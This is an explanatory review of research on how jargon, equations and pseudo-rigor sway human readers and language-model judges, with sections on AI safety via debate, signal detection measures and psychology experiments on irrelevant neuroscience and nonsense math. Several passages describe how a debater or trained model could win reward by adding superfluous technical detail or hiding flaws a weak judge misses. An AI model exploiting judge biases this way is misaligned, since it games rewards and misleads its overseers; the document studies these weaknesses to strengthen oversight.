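# Technical jargon, equations and pseudo-rigor as credibility cues for human and language-model judges

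## How a judge can be swayed by technical presentation

Technical terms, equations, statistics and a proof-like layout can make a claim more believable, whether or not they give any reason to think it true. Psychologists have studied this effect in human readers. AI researchers now study it in language models (programs trained on large amounts of text that can write and grade prose), because developers increasingly use these models to decide which answers are right.

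One wrong answer to the question of why Europe is warmer in July than in January is "Because the Earth is closer to the Sun in July." A more technical version adds, "Irradiance obeys E = L/4πd², and with an orbital eccentricity of 0.0167 the flux at perihelion exceeds the flux at aphelion by 6.9%." Every figure in the added sentence is correct. A reader who knows that perihelion, the point of the orbit nearest the Sun, falls in early January will see that the sentence counts against the answer, but to a reader who doesn't, it seems to prove the answer.

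A credibility cue is any feature of a message that makes it more believable, whether or not it bears on the truth of the claim. Relying on such cues is often sensible, since people who use a field's vocabulary correctly tend to know the field. Technical dressing is a credibility cue made up of jargon, equations, statistics or scientific detail that adds no support to the answer it accompanies. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, use the term pro-jargon bias for the tendency to take specialized language as a sign of rigor or expertise even when it contributes nothing.

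Pseudo-rigor looks like careful derivation or proof but lacks valid steps. For example, someone could argue that irradiance falls with distance, temperature rises with irradiance, and July is warmer than January, so Earth must be closer to the Sun in July. The conclusion looks as sound as the other steps, but it doesn't follow because it assumes that only distance changes between the two months. The height of the Sun and the length of the day also change, and they explain the temperature difference.

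Much technical detail is true and relevant, and a judge is right to give it weight. An explanation of the seasons might state that the Earth's axis tilts by about 23.4 degrees, so at 50 degrees north the noon Sun stands some 63 degrees above the horizon in late June and 17 degrees in late December, and level ground receives roughly three times as much direct sunlight at noon in June. Other detail is true but irrelevant, such as the temperature of the Sun's surface, which is about 5,500 degrees Celsius in both January and July. Psychologists have run experiments with irrelevant additions of this kind, including neuroscience. Detail can also be false or meaningless, like a remark that summer photons couple to the thermal eigenstate of the atmosphere. Looking things up will expose false detail and perhaps meaningless detail, but not irrelevant detail, because the fact is true and only its link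 to the answer is missing.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge's verdict

Credibility cues are a particular problem for debate, a method of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a game between two such systems. Both receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to attack weaknesses in the other's case. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters more often assign two opposing answers, which guarantees that one side defends a wrong one.

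Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and a judge, who can ask questions in some versions, decides whether to believe it. There is no opponent to point out when an equation is irrelevant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In the experiments it reviews, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this comparison may favor debate, because an adviser forced to argue for an answer it would not endorse is a poor baseline. When they let the adviser defend its own solutions to coding and logic problems, consultancy still made the judge more likely to agree with both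 right and wrong solutions.

Because human time is expensive, many experiments use a language-model judge, which grades answers or picks the winner of a debate. Researchers often choose a judge weaker than the debaters to imitate a future in which supervisors are less capable than the systems they supervise. A lay judge, a person without training in the subject, is at a similar disadvantage.

A judge's weaknesses matter so much in debate because debate is a training method. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for each output and is adjusted so that highly rewarded outputs become more common. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) took the reward directly from a language-model judge. One player wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, the other criticized it, and the judge voted eight times. If six votes went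 to the player who wrote the solution, that player received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

A reward such as 0.75, the share of votes a solution wins, does not show why the judge voted as it did. Suppose a wrong solution wins two of eight votes when written plainly and four when it includes a superfluous lemma. The lemma doubles the solution's reward, so training makes superfluous lemmas more common, even if no one, including the system, intends this. Gaining reward by exploiting scoring errors instead of doing the task better is called reward hacking, and favoring a solution for its unnecessary technical detail is one such error.

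Irving and colleagues had reason to hope that debate would protect the judge. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to defend every part of a story while the opponent can choose one part to refute. Counting primes shows how this could work even for a judge who knows little mathematics. Say Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. At least one of these two counts is false, and Bob, who knows the true figures, points to it. Alice then splits that half again, and after about twenty rounds they are disputing a single number. The judge only has to do some simple arithmetic along the way and then check whether that number is prime.

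Irving and colleagues consider a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater names the first faulty lemma, the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. Even if that inference is full of terms the judge doesn't know, like "left adjoint" and "forgetful functor", the judge can sometimes see that the conclusion follows from premises on which the debaters agree. Irving and colleagues then ask whether people are really good at this, and whether a debater could slip in a statement that appears logical but hides a flaw the opponent misses. Pseudo-rigorous statements are of this kind. If the judge ends up admitting ignorance, little harm follows, but Irving and colleagues think successful lies could be disastrous, and they leave it to experiment to find out which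 happens.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed debate experiments with people in all three roles, because language models of the time could not hold a real debate. For instance, two experts would argue before a layperson, with one of the experts told to lie. In an early informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson picked the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest expert never noticed and so never corrected. Irving and Askell also wanted to test whether debates about statistical questions make it too easy to lie with statistics, and whether limiting debaters to certain styles would make their arguments easier to judge.

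### Two ways a cue can change a verdict

If judges accept more wrong answers when the answers include equations, the equations may have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, perhaps because checking them uses up the judge's attention. Or they may have made every answer look somewhat better, so that the judge accepts more answers overall, both right and wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions on uncertain evidence, measures these two effects separately. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the example of a jury, where instructions about reasonable doubt change its willingness to convict but not its ability to distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

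Signal detection theory supposes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, which can be weak or strong. The strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong answers and one, with a higher average, for right answers. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, or criterion, written c, is the strength above which the judge accepts an answer, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily.

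Both quantities come from two rejection rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that get through, is 1 − CRR. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, use these formulas for language-model judges that assess answers about images:

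d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

A hypothetical judge rejects 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones when all are written plainly. Since z(70%) is 0.52 and z(20%) is −0.84, its sensitivity (d′) is about 1.37 and its threshold for accepting an answer (c) is about −0.16. The table adds two hypothetical kinds of technical presentation, one that lowers this threshold and one that makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

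| Answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Dressing that lowers the threshold | 53% | 10% | 1.36 | −0.60 |
| Dressing that blurs the difference | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

The technical presentation that lowers the threshold for accepting answers raises the share of wrong answers the judge accepts from 30% to 47%, even though the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as before. If half the answers are wrong, overall accuracy falls only from 75% to 71.5%, because the judge also accepts more right answers. In training, accepting more right answers does not make up for accepting more wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches a system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward the system deserved.

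The distinction also affects which remedies work. A stricter threshold can fix the problem in the second row of the table, but if the judge has lost information, as in the third row, no threshold can restore it. However, d′ is independent of the threshold only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no verdicts alone aren't enough to check this. Small changes in d′ therefore deserve little weight.

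Experiments still need to test whether technical dressing helps the wrong side more than the right side. In a debate the judge compares two answers, so a cue that only makes answers look better helps whichever side uses it. If the invented judge picks the answer that leaves the stronger impression, the right side wins about 83% of plain debates. That figure falls to 74% if only the wrong side uses the threshold-lowering dressing, rises to 90% if only the right side does, and stays at 83% if both do. The blurring kind lowers it to 71% even when both sides use it. An experiment showing that jargon wins votes for a dishonest side should therefore also give the same jargon to the honest side, as Liu and colleagues did in their debates about detective stories.

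It is unclear whether technical presentation sways lay people or language models more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the weaker language models tested showed no comparable gain and some became less accurate. The study did not vary the amount of jargon, so this is evidence about judging debates in general. A language model has processed far more mathematics than a layperson has read and can check a short equation in seconds. But Kenton and colleagues, like most who train against such a judge, kept the judge frozen throughout. A frozen judge that is swayed by a superfluous lemma once will probably be swayed by it again on the next problem, while the debater keeps learning.

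## Irrelevant neuroscience added to explanations

Many people find an explanation of behavior more satisfying when it mentions the brain, even if that adds nothing to the explanation. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a 2008 paper by Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and three other researchers, reported this effect, and psychologists have since repeated and varied the experiment dozens of times. Irrelevant neuroscience is therefore one of the best-measured kinds of unnecessary technical detail. The experiments are simpler than a debate, because a reader sees one explanation, or sometimes two, and nobody objects that the neuroscience is irrelevant.

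The 2008 study used 18 findings from psychology. One was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it, when the true figure is 50%. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. A second version of each explanation added that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why knowing a fact would make people overestimate how many others know it.

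Three groups rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3: 81 novices, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience and 48 neuroscience experts. All three preferred good explanations to bad ones. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) gives the original averages as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for bad ones. Among novices and students, adding neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations most. Among experts, it did not raise ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered ratings of good ones.

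In the 2008 study, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations more than those of good ones, so it seemed to make people worse at telling the two apart. Several later experiments showed no such decline in people's ability to distinguish them.

### Length, jargon and the pull of the brain

The explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without, so readers may have preferred them for their length. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, noticed that adding neuroscience also changed the sentence structure. In the plain bad explanation, "because" introduced a restatement of the finding, so the circularity was easy to spot. In the version with neuroscience, "because" introduced a claim about the frontal lobes, and the restatement became a separate sentence.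 This change alone could explain why bad explanations were rated higher with neuroscience. In Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, a blogger who admired the original study thought it impossible to say whether the gain was large or small, and warned against "the allure of that which confirms what we already thought we knew."

In four experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked 385 college students to rate explanations that ended with an irrelevant sentence from neuroscience, one from another field, or no added sentence. The rest of each explanation stayed the same. The table shows how many points higher students rated explanations with the neuroscience sentence than each alternative on a seven-point scale.

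| Experiment | Over no added sentence | Over social science | Over other natural sciences and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | | |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | |
| 3 | | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 4 | | 0.29 | 0.36 |

In the first experiment, adding a neuroscience sentence raised ratings by more than the 0.70-point difference between good and circular explanations, so on average a circular explanation with neuroscience did at least as well as a good one without it. Some of this gain may have come from sentences that were slightly relevant. Before the second experiment, the researchers cut some jargon and any wording that might explain something. For instance, they changed a sentence about frontal areas known to control attention to say only that frontal areas were active. The gain fell to 0.48 points, less than the 0.80-point difference between good and circular explanations. In all four experiments,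 good and circular explanations gained about the same amount, which is what we would expect if neuroscience lowered the threshold for accepting an explanation.

Length cannot explain these results, because sentences from social science were about as long as the neuroscience ones and added only 0.18 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The prestige of science cannot explain them either. When 39 other students saw the sentences on their own and judged how well they would suit a textbook or an academic publication, those from other natural sciences and mathematics scored at least as high as the neuroscience ones. These sentences contained gene names, stochastic processes and, for a finding about arithmetic in infants, a formula for the time it takes to reach a target: T = a + b log₂(1 + D/S). Yet they raised ratings by 0.20 points more than the social science sentences in the third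 experiment and by slightly less in the fourth. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind, so a fact about the brain seems to bear on a psychological finding in a way that a fact about genes does not. On this account, technical detail has to look relevant before it adds much to an explanation's appeal.

The students also worked on syllogisms and trick questions, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat costs a dollar more and the two together cost $1.10. Those who did better were somewhat better at telling good explanations from circular ones in three of the four experiments, but neuroscience swayed them about as much as it swayed the others.

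*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested the effect of length by padding plain explanations and trimming those with neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to +3, students and paid online workers gave explanations with neuroscience an average of 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Length therefore raised ratings about as much as neuroscience did, and the two effects were independent. An experiment that adds technical material without controlling for length will overstate the material's effect. The British Psychological Society criticized a later study of articles about education because the articles with extra neuroscience were also longer and had more pictures.

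In another of the 2015 experiments, some readers saw plain references to "brain scans" and a "visual area" while others saw "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". Both kinds of explanation scored higher than explanations without neuroscience, which averaged −0.03, but the technical terms raised ratings no more than the plain ones. The gains in these experiments therefore came from the subject of the extra sentence, and hardly at all from difficult words. Jargon could still mislead readers in other settings, and Kimmo Eriksson had already found that a meaningless equation raised ratings of research summaries.

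Weisberg and colleagues also found that one item, on a lapse of attention called the attentional blink, gained almost nothing from the added neuroscience. The neuroscience was in a separate sentence, and several readers remarked that it was unrelated to the rest. In the experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, the neuroscience was also in a separate sentence but still made the explanations seem better, so separating it does not reliably prevent the effect.

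Irrelevant neuroscience may make psychological explanations more appealing because neuroscience is the more basic science. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this idea in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They ordered six sciences so that each could be explained in terms of the next: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They then wrote good and bad explanations of 24 findings, half of them with an irrelevant detail from the next science, such as chemistry for a finding in biology. For physics, the detail concerned smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The versions for each finding differed in length by no more than four words. Overall, 259 students and online workers rated explanations with the added detail 1.26 on average and the others 1.04. The gain was clearest for psychology and weaker for physics, chemistry, biology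 and neuroscience. In social science, a detail from psychology lowered ratings from 1.13 to 0.90.

This fits the other experiments fairly well. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had added genetics and computer science to explanations of findings in psychology, but neuroscience is the more obvious next level down from psychology. Readers in both studies also rated it the most rigorous and prestigious science. Irrelevant neuroscience seems to appeal to readers partly because they prefer more basic causes in general, and partly for a reason specific to the mind and the brain.

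Among the online workers in the experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, bad explanations gained more than good ones, as in 2008. Bad explanations rose from 0.52 to 0.99, while good ones rose from 1.71 to 1.80. The students showed no such difference. One of the items may be a reason for caution about the extra gain. Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they also do it when another male is near, because they are defending territory. The bad explanation never mentioned aggression, but the added detail did, by stating that aggressive behavior goes with high levels of testosterone. Experts had confirmed that this detail explained nothing, but it still gave readers a hint of the correct explanation.

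### Brain images

Articles about the brain often come with colored scans, and many scholars came to believe that the pictures themselves sway readers. The main evidence was another 2008 study, by David McCabe and Alan Castel. In one experiment, people read a news article about using brain scans to detect criminals, with or without a picture of frontal-lobe activity. They then rated how much they agreed that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector, on a four-point scale. The picture raised agreement by 0.26 points.

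In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran this experiment ten more times, with 1,971 people. When they pooled the results with the original data, adding a brain image produced a gain of 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). To check whether the public had become warier of brain science since 2008, they also repeated the experiment with neuroscience text five times, using only bad explanations. Combined with the original result, these repeats showed that the text raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57).

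Michael and colleagues suggest that the picture added little because the article was already about brain scans. The first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues is consistent with this. Placing a brain image under the neuroscience sentence raised ratings by a further 0.05 points, which could easily be chance.

One of McCabe and Castel's other comparisons had a different flaw. Readers saw a fictional study that concluded television could improve mathematical ability because watching television and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe. Some readers got a bar chart of total activity in the lobe. Others got a picture showing that the activity had a similar shape and location in both cases. The conclusion rested on this similarity, so the picture supported it better than the chart did. Readers who found the picture more convincing were responding to evidence, so it does not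 count as technical dressing as defined here.

### Expertise

In the first of two tests by Väth and colleagues, 887 students of biology and biochemistry at the University of Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2, in a lecture that one of the researchers gave between 2008 and 2022. Väth and colleagues report two sets of averages that do not match, but in both, adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average by about half a point and hardly changed the bad one's. Results from single years varied a lot, and the overall pattern settled only after about 400 ratings, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the 22 neuroscience students of 2008.

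The second test was a preregistered online study that used all 18 findings. Its 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to postdocs and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Participants with less expertise rated explanations higher when they contained neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise grew. The most expert participants rated bad explanations lower when they contained neuroscience. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Väth and colleagues found no sign that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones, but they had planned for 1,000 participants, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

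Expertise did not make people clearly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Even some experienced academics rated circular explanations two or three out of three. Knowing the field seems to have helped experts discount an irrelevant sentence about the brain, but not notice that an explanation was empty.

The protection is also narrow. Scientists from other fields still prefer explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, and Weisberg and colleagues point out that the students taking a neuroscience course in their 2008 study were more attracted to it than the beginners were. A general scientific education or a single neuroscience course may therefore not protect a lay judge.

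### From ratings to verdicts

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications as confirming the effect. Across about 13,000 observations of laypeople, adding neuroscience raised ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). With a gain of that size, a random reader of the version with neuroscience would give a higher rating than a random reader of the plain version about 57% of the time. Chance doesn't explain about 87% of the variation in results, and the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. Without eight outlying experiments, the average falls to 0.20 and the plausible range narrows to 0.00 to 0.40. The average may also be somewhat too high, since small experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published in a journal.

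Irrelevant neuroscience had a stronger effect as text than as images. The gain was also larger when the same readers judged explanations with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when each reader saw only one kind (0.18). In an experiment by Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, a brain picture raised ratings by half a standard deviation if readers had already seen a version without it, and not at all if they saw the picture first. People seldom see both versions of an explanation in ordinary life, but a debate judge always has a rival answer to compare.

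The effect depended even more on what readers were asked. Adding neuroscience raised ratings by 0.28 standard deviations when readers judged how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well they understood it, but by only 0.09 when they judged whether they agreed with a conclusion or found it convincing. The analysts made this division after looking at the data, and 11 of the 18 experiments on convincingness were the original brain-image experiment and its ten repetitions, so part of the difference comes from comparing images with text. But the other seven gave similarly small effects, between −0.08 and 0.12.

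In an experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, adding irrelevant neuroscience to an article raised readers' sense of understanding by almost a full standard deviation and slightly raised their rating of the article's quality. The neuroscience didn't make the article more convincing or affect whether readers spotted a flaw in the study described.

Mock-jury experiments come closest to real trials, and their results are mixed. Mock jurors have rated lie detection by brain scan as better evidence than other methods, but another experiment found that such evidence had no effect on guilty verdicts. Information about a defendant's brain has more reliably moved jurors from the death penalty to life imprisonment. But brain damage may be relevant to how responsible the defendant is, so jurors who give it weight are not necessarily responding to the technical presentation.

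Neuroscience can raise a reader's rating of a circular explanation without changing the verdict, because the reader may still find the explanation inadequate. The verdict changes only for answers close to the acceptance threshold. Suppose a judge rejects 70% of wrong answers, and neuroscience strengthens the judge's impression of every answer by 0.28 standard deviations, the gain found for satisfaction. The false acceptance rate would rise from 30% to about 40%. With the gain found for convincingness, 0.09, it would rise to about 33%. For a stricter judge who accepts 5% of wrong answers without neuroscience, the rate would rise to about 9% or 6%, respectively. These calculations are rough, since nobody knows whether ratings and impressions of correctness change by the same amount. They do suggest that rating experiments overstate how often a judge would reach the wrong verdict, but that the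 full effect would appear in the scores of a judge who awards marks instead of accepting or rejecting answers.

Weisberg and colleagues used a setup closer to a debate. They showed students and online workers a good and a bad explanation side by side and asked which was more satisfying, or whether the two were equal. Readers picked the good explanation in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation included neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. The drop in the last case came mainly from the students. Among online workers, the result in that case was not reliably different from the result with no neuroscience.

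Many readers said the neuroscience had influenced them. In the two groups that saw it, 58% of the written reasons used terms related to the brain, and 84% of those treated the neuroscience as a merit. A few readers objected, including a student who wrote that naming frontal areas "just states where the processing is occurring." In a debate, the opponent could point this out to every reader.

The researchers did not test pairs in which only the good explanation mentioned the brain, so we can't tell from the experiment whether neuroscience would help a good explanation as much as a bad one. The experiment may also overstate the danger to a debate judge, because readers chose the explanation they found more satisfying, and irrelevant neuroscience has its largest effect on satisfaction. A debate judge has to decide which answer is correct, so the loss of 12 percentage points is probably near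 the largest loss that irrelevant neuroscience would cause there.

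## Meaningless equations and jargon added to research summaries and false claims

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested an equation that had no connection to the text around it, whereas a fact about the brain at least sounds relevant to a finding in psychology. Kimmo Eriksson, a pure mathematician who had moved into social science and cultural studies, thought researchers in those fields often used mathematics badly, sometimes only to make a paper look impressive. He wanted better evidence than his own impressions.

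He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research reports. Each person read the abstracts, or opening summaries, of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper studied food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other studied how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. At the end of one abstract, which he picked at random, Eriksson added this sentence:

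> A mathematical model (TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf) is developed to describe sequential effects.

He had adapted it from a 1984 paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything that T, f or d could stand for, and the sentence doesn't define these symbols. A reader can notice this without knowing any mathematics, by asking what f is.

Half the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half saw it in the other, so any preference for one paper cancels out and the remaining difference is the gain from the added sentence. The table shows that gain by field of degree, with confidence intervals calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

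| Field of degree | People | Gain in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Accounts of the experiment disagree about people with medical degrees. Eriksson's abstract lists medicine among the fields in which he did not find the effect, but Good Authority's blog post *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) reported that the medical group was impressed. The table supports neither account, because a gain of 3.0 points among 16 people could easily be chance, and the interval includes both no gain and a gain larger than the average in the humanities.

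Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not rate research higher when its abstract ended with a meaningless equation, but they did not clearly rate it lower either, as they should have. Their ratings were about one point lower on average with the equation, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Experience of reading research did not help. The most experienced readers, who had read more than a hundred reports, rated research higher with the equation by at least as much as those who had read fewer.

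The experiment is weak evidence about judges. It used two abstracts and one added sentence, and the subgroups are small. No version added a plain sentence of the same length, and length alone raised ratings in the neuroscience experiments. Eriksson also didn't test a version that mentioned a model without showing the equation. Readers who can't follow the symbols might reasonably assume that building a model took more work and rate the research higher for that. Participants were not asked whether the findings were true. Eriksson adds that the science graduates may differ from the others in something besides mathematical training. The Good Authority post first described his participants as scholars, then corrected this in a postscript that called the experiment "at best a pilot study" for conclusions about academia.

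### False health claims

Eriksson added his sentence to sound research, but a debate judge also has to deal with false claims presented in technical form. Kuru and Zhang's *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* (2026) comes closer to that situation. They showed 900 adults in Singapore false messages about COVID-19 vaccines and genetically modified food, except for a control group, which read about an unrelated topic. Some of the false messages were plain, while others had a formal tone, structured reasoning, invented statistics and a mistaken conclusion about cause and effect.

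Readers rated the plain false messages 0.45 standard deviations less credible than the control message, and the pseudoscientific versions about as credible as the control message. Pseudoscience raised credibility ratings by 0.38 standard deviations over the plain version, so a random reader of the pseudoscientific version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the plain version about 61% of the time. If a judge's impression of correctness rose by the same amount, a false acceptance rate of 30% would become about 44%.

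Greater credibility did not reliably change what people believed about the risks. Most of the gain in credibility came from the vaccine messages, but the pseudoscience raised perceived risk only for genetically modified food. The pseudoscience also lost most of its advantage when the message complained of censorship by media and governments.

Feeling confident with numbers did not protect people from the pseudoscience. When the message made no complaint about censorship, the pseudoscience raised confident people's estimate of the vaccine's risk more than other people's, although Kuru and Zhang call this result provisional. They also measured actual skill with numbers, but the measure was too unreliable to show whether skill protects anyone.

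Kuru and Zhang changed tone, reasoning and statistics together, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from jargon. They also didn't apply the same changes to any true health claims, so the experiment can't show whether pseudoscience makes true and false claims harder to tell apart or makes every claim look better.

Readers can react to technical language in opposite ways. In *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, an interview study with older adults, one participant believed that sunscreen causes breast cancer because the speaker "named the chemicals that were in the sunscreen." Another said they would look up words that ordinary people don't understand.

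### Equations and jargon that put readers off

Technical form can also deter readers because it is hard to read. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson of the University of Bristol compared the number of equations per page in more than 600 evolutionary biology papers from 1998 with how often other scientists cited them. Times Higher Education's *Maths-heavy papers put biologists off* (2012) reported that each additional equation per page was associated with 28% fewer citations, and that the most mathematical papers received about half as many citations as those with little or no mathematics. In the University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details*, Fawcett noted that equations in an appendix made no difference, though he would rather authors explained their equations than hid them.

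The reply *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology* blamed readers' lack of mathematics and objected that a citation in a long list need not show that anyone understood the paper. Citations are an even poorer measure of belief, because a biologist can skip a paper full of equations without doubting it. Heavily mathematical papers may also cover subjects that fewer people work on. Fawcett and Higginson's result is good evidence that equations deter readers who can choose what to read, but a judge doesn't have that choice.

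*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph contained either ten technical terms or plain equivalents. The plain version averaged 5.27 on a seven-point scale of how easy the text was to process, and the jargon version averaged 4.57. Definitions that appeared when readers moved the mouse over a term did not help.

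Readers who found the text harder also resisted it more, for example by agreeing that the messages were not very credible. Those who resisted more saw greater risks and supported the technologies less. The estimated loss of support from jargon through these links was only 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. This estimate rests on correlations between answers given in a single sitting, so it is weaker evidence than the difference in ease of reading.

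Plain language can also make a text seem more credible. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews several studies of the "easiness effect", in which non-experts find easier texts more credible, feel more confident deciding for themselves and see less need to consult an expert. However, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) found that jargon did not lower a text's credibility or its author's apparent expertise, and that avoiding it only made the author seem more honest and well-meaning. A debater with a weak case might therefore be more persuasive writing simply, and banning jargon from debates would still leave the judge exposed to style.

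### Jargon as a filler for gaps

Jargon raised ratings in some experiments and lowered them in others. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) noticed that researchers who found a gain had mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were. Researchers who found a loss had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly good explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. Cruz and Lombrozo varied all three factors in the first three of their nine experiments, which involved 6,698 people altogether.

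One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A version with added jargon also mentioned colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves. The complete explanation described each step, from the static electricity that crushing produces to the light, and a minimal explanation was between the circular and complete ones in detail. The table shows how much the added jargon changed the average ratings.

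| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon instead of plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon instead of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The three changes of 0.10 or less could be due to chance. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Without it, circular explanations averaged about 2.8 for satisfaction and complete ones about 4.4, so adding jargon closed less than half the gap.

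Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that an unfamiliar term placed there fills it. Readers did rate circular explanations as having fewer gaps when the explanations contained jargon. The effect persisted when the researchers made up the words, replacing "hydrolysis" with "dryholysis", for example, so readers can't have been learning anything from them. It also persisted when the explanations looked like social media posts. The writer's apparent expertise doesn't seem to explain the effect on its own, because jargon also made the writers of complete explanations seem more expert without making those explanations more satisfying.

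This suggests that jargon in a debate helps the side with the emptier case most. If so, giving both sides the same jargon would not cancel its effect, since the side with a full explanation would gain nothing and might become harder to follow. However, the experiments compared good and bad explanations of true findings, so this may not hold when a wrong answer comes with a detailed explanation that looks complete.

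### Training, prestige and the reader's task

Only training in the relevant subject protected readers. Eriksson's science graduates did not rate a summary higher for including the equation, and neuroscience experts likewise gave no credit for irrelevant neuroscience. Wide reading and confidence with numbers did not protect readers.

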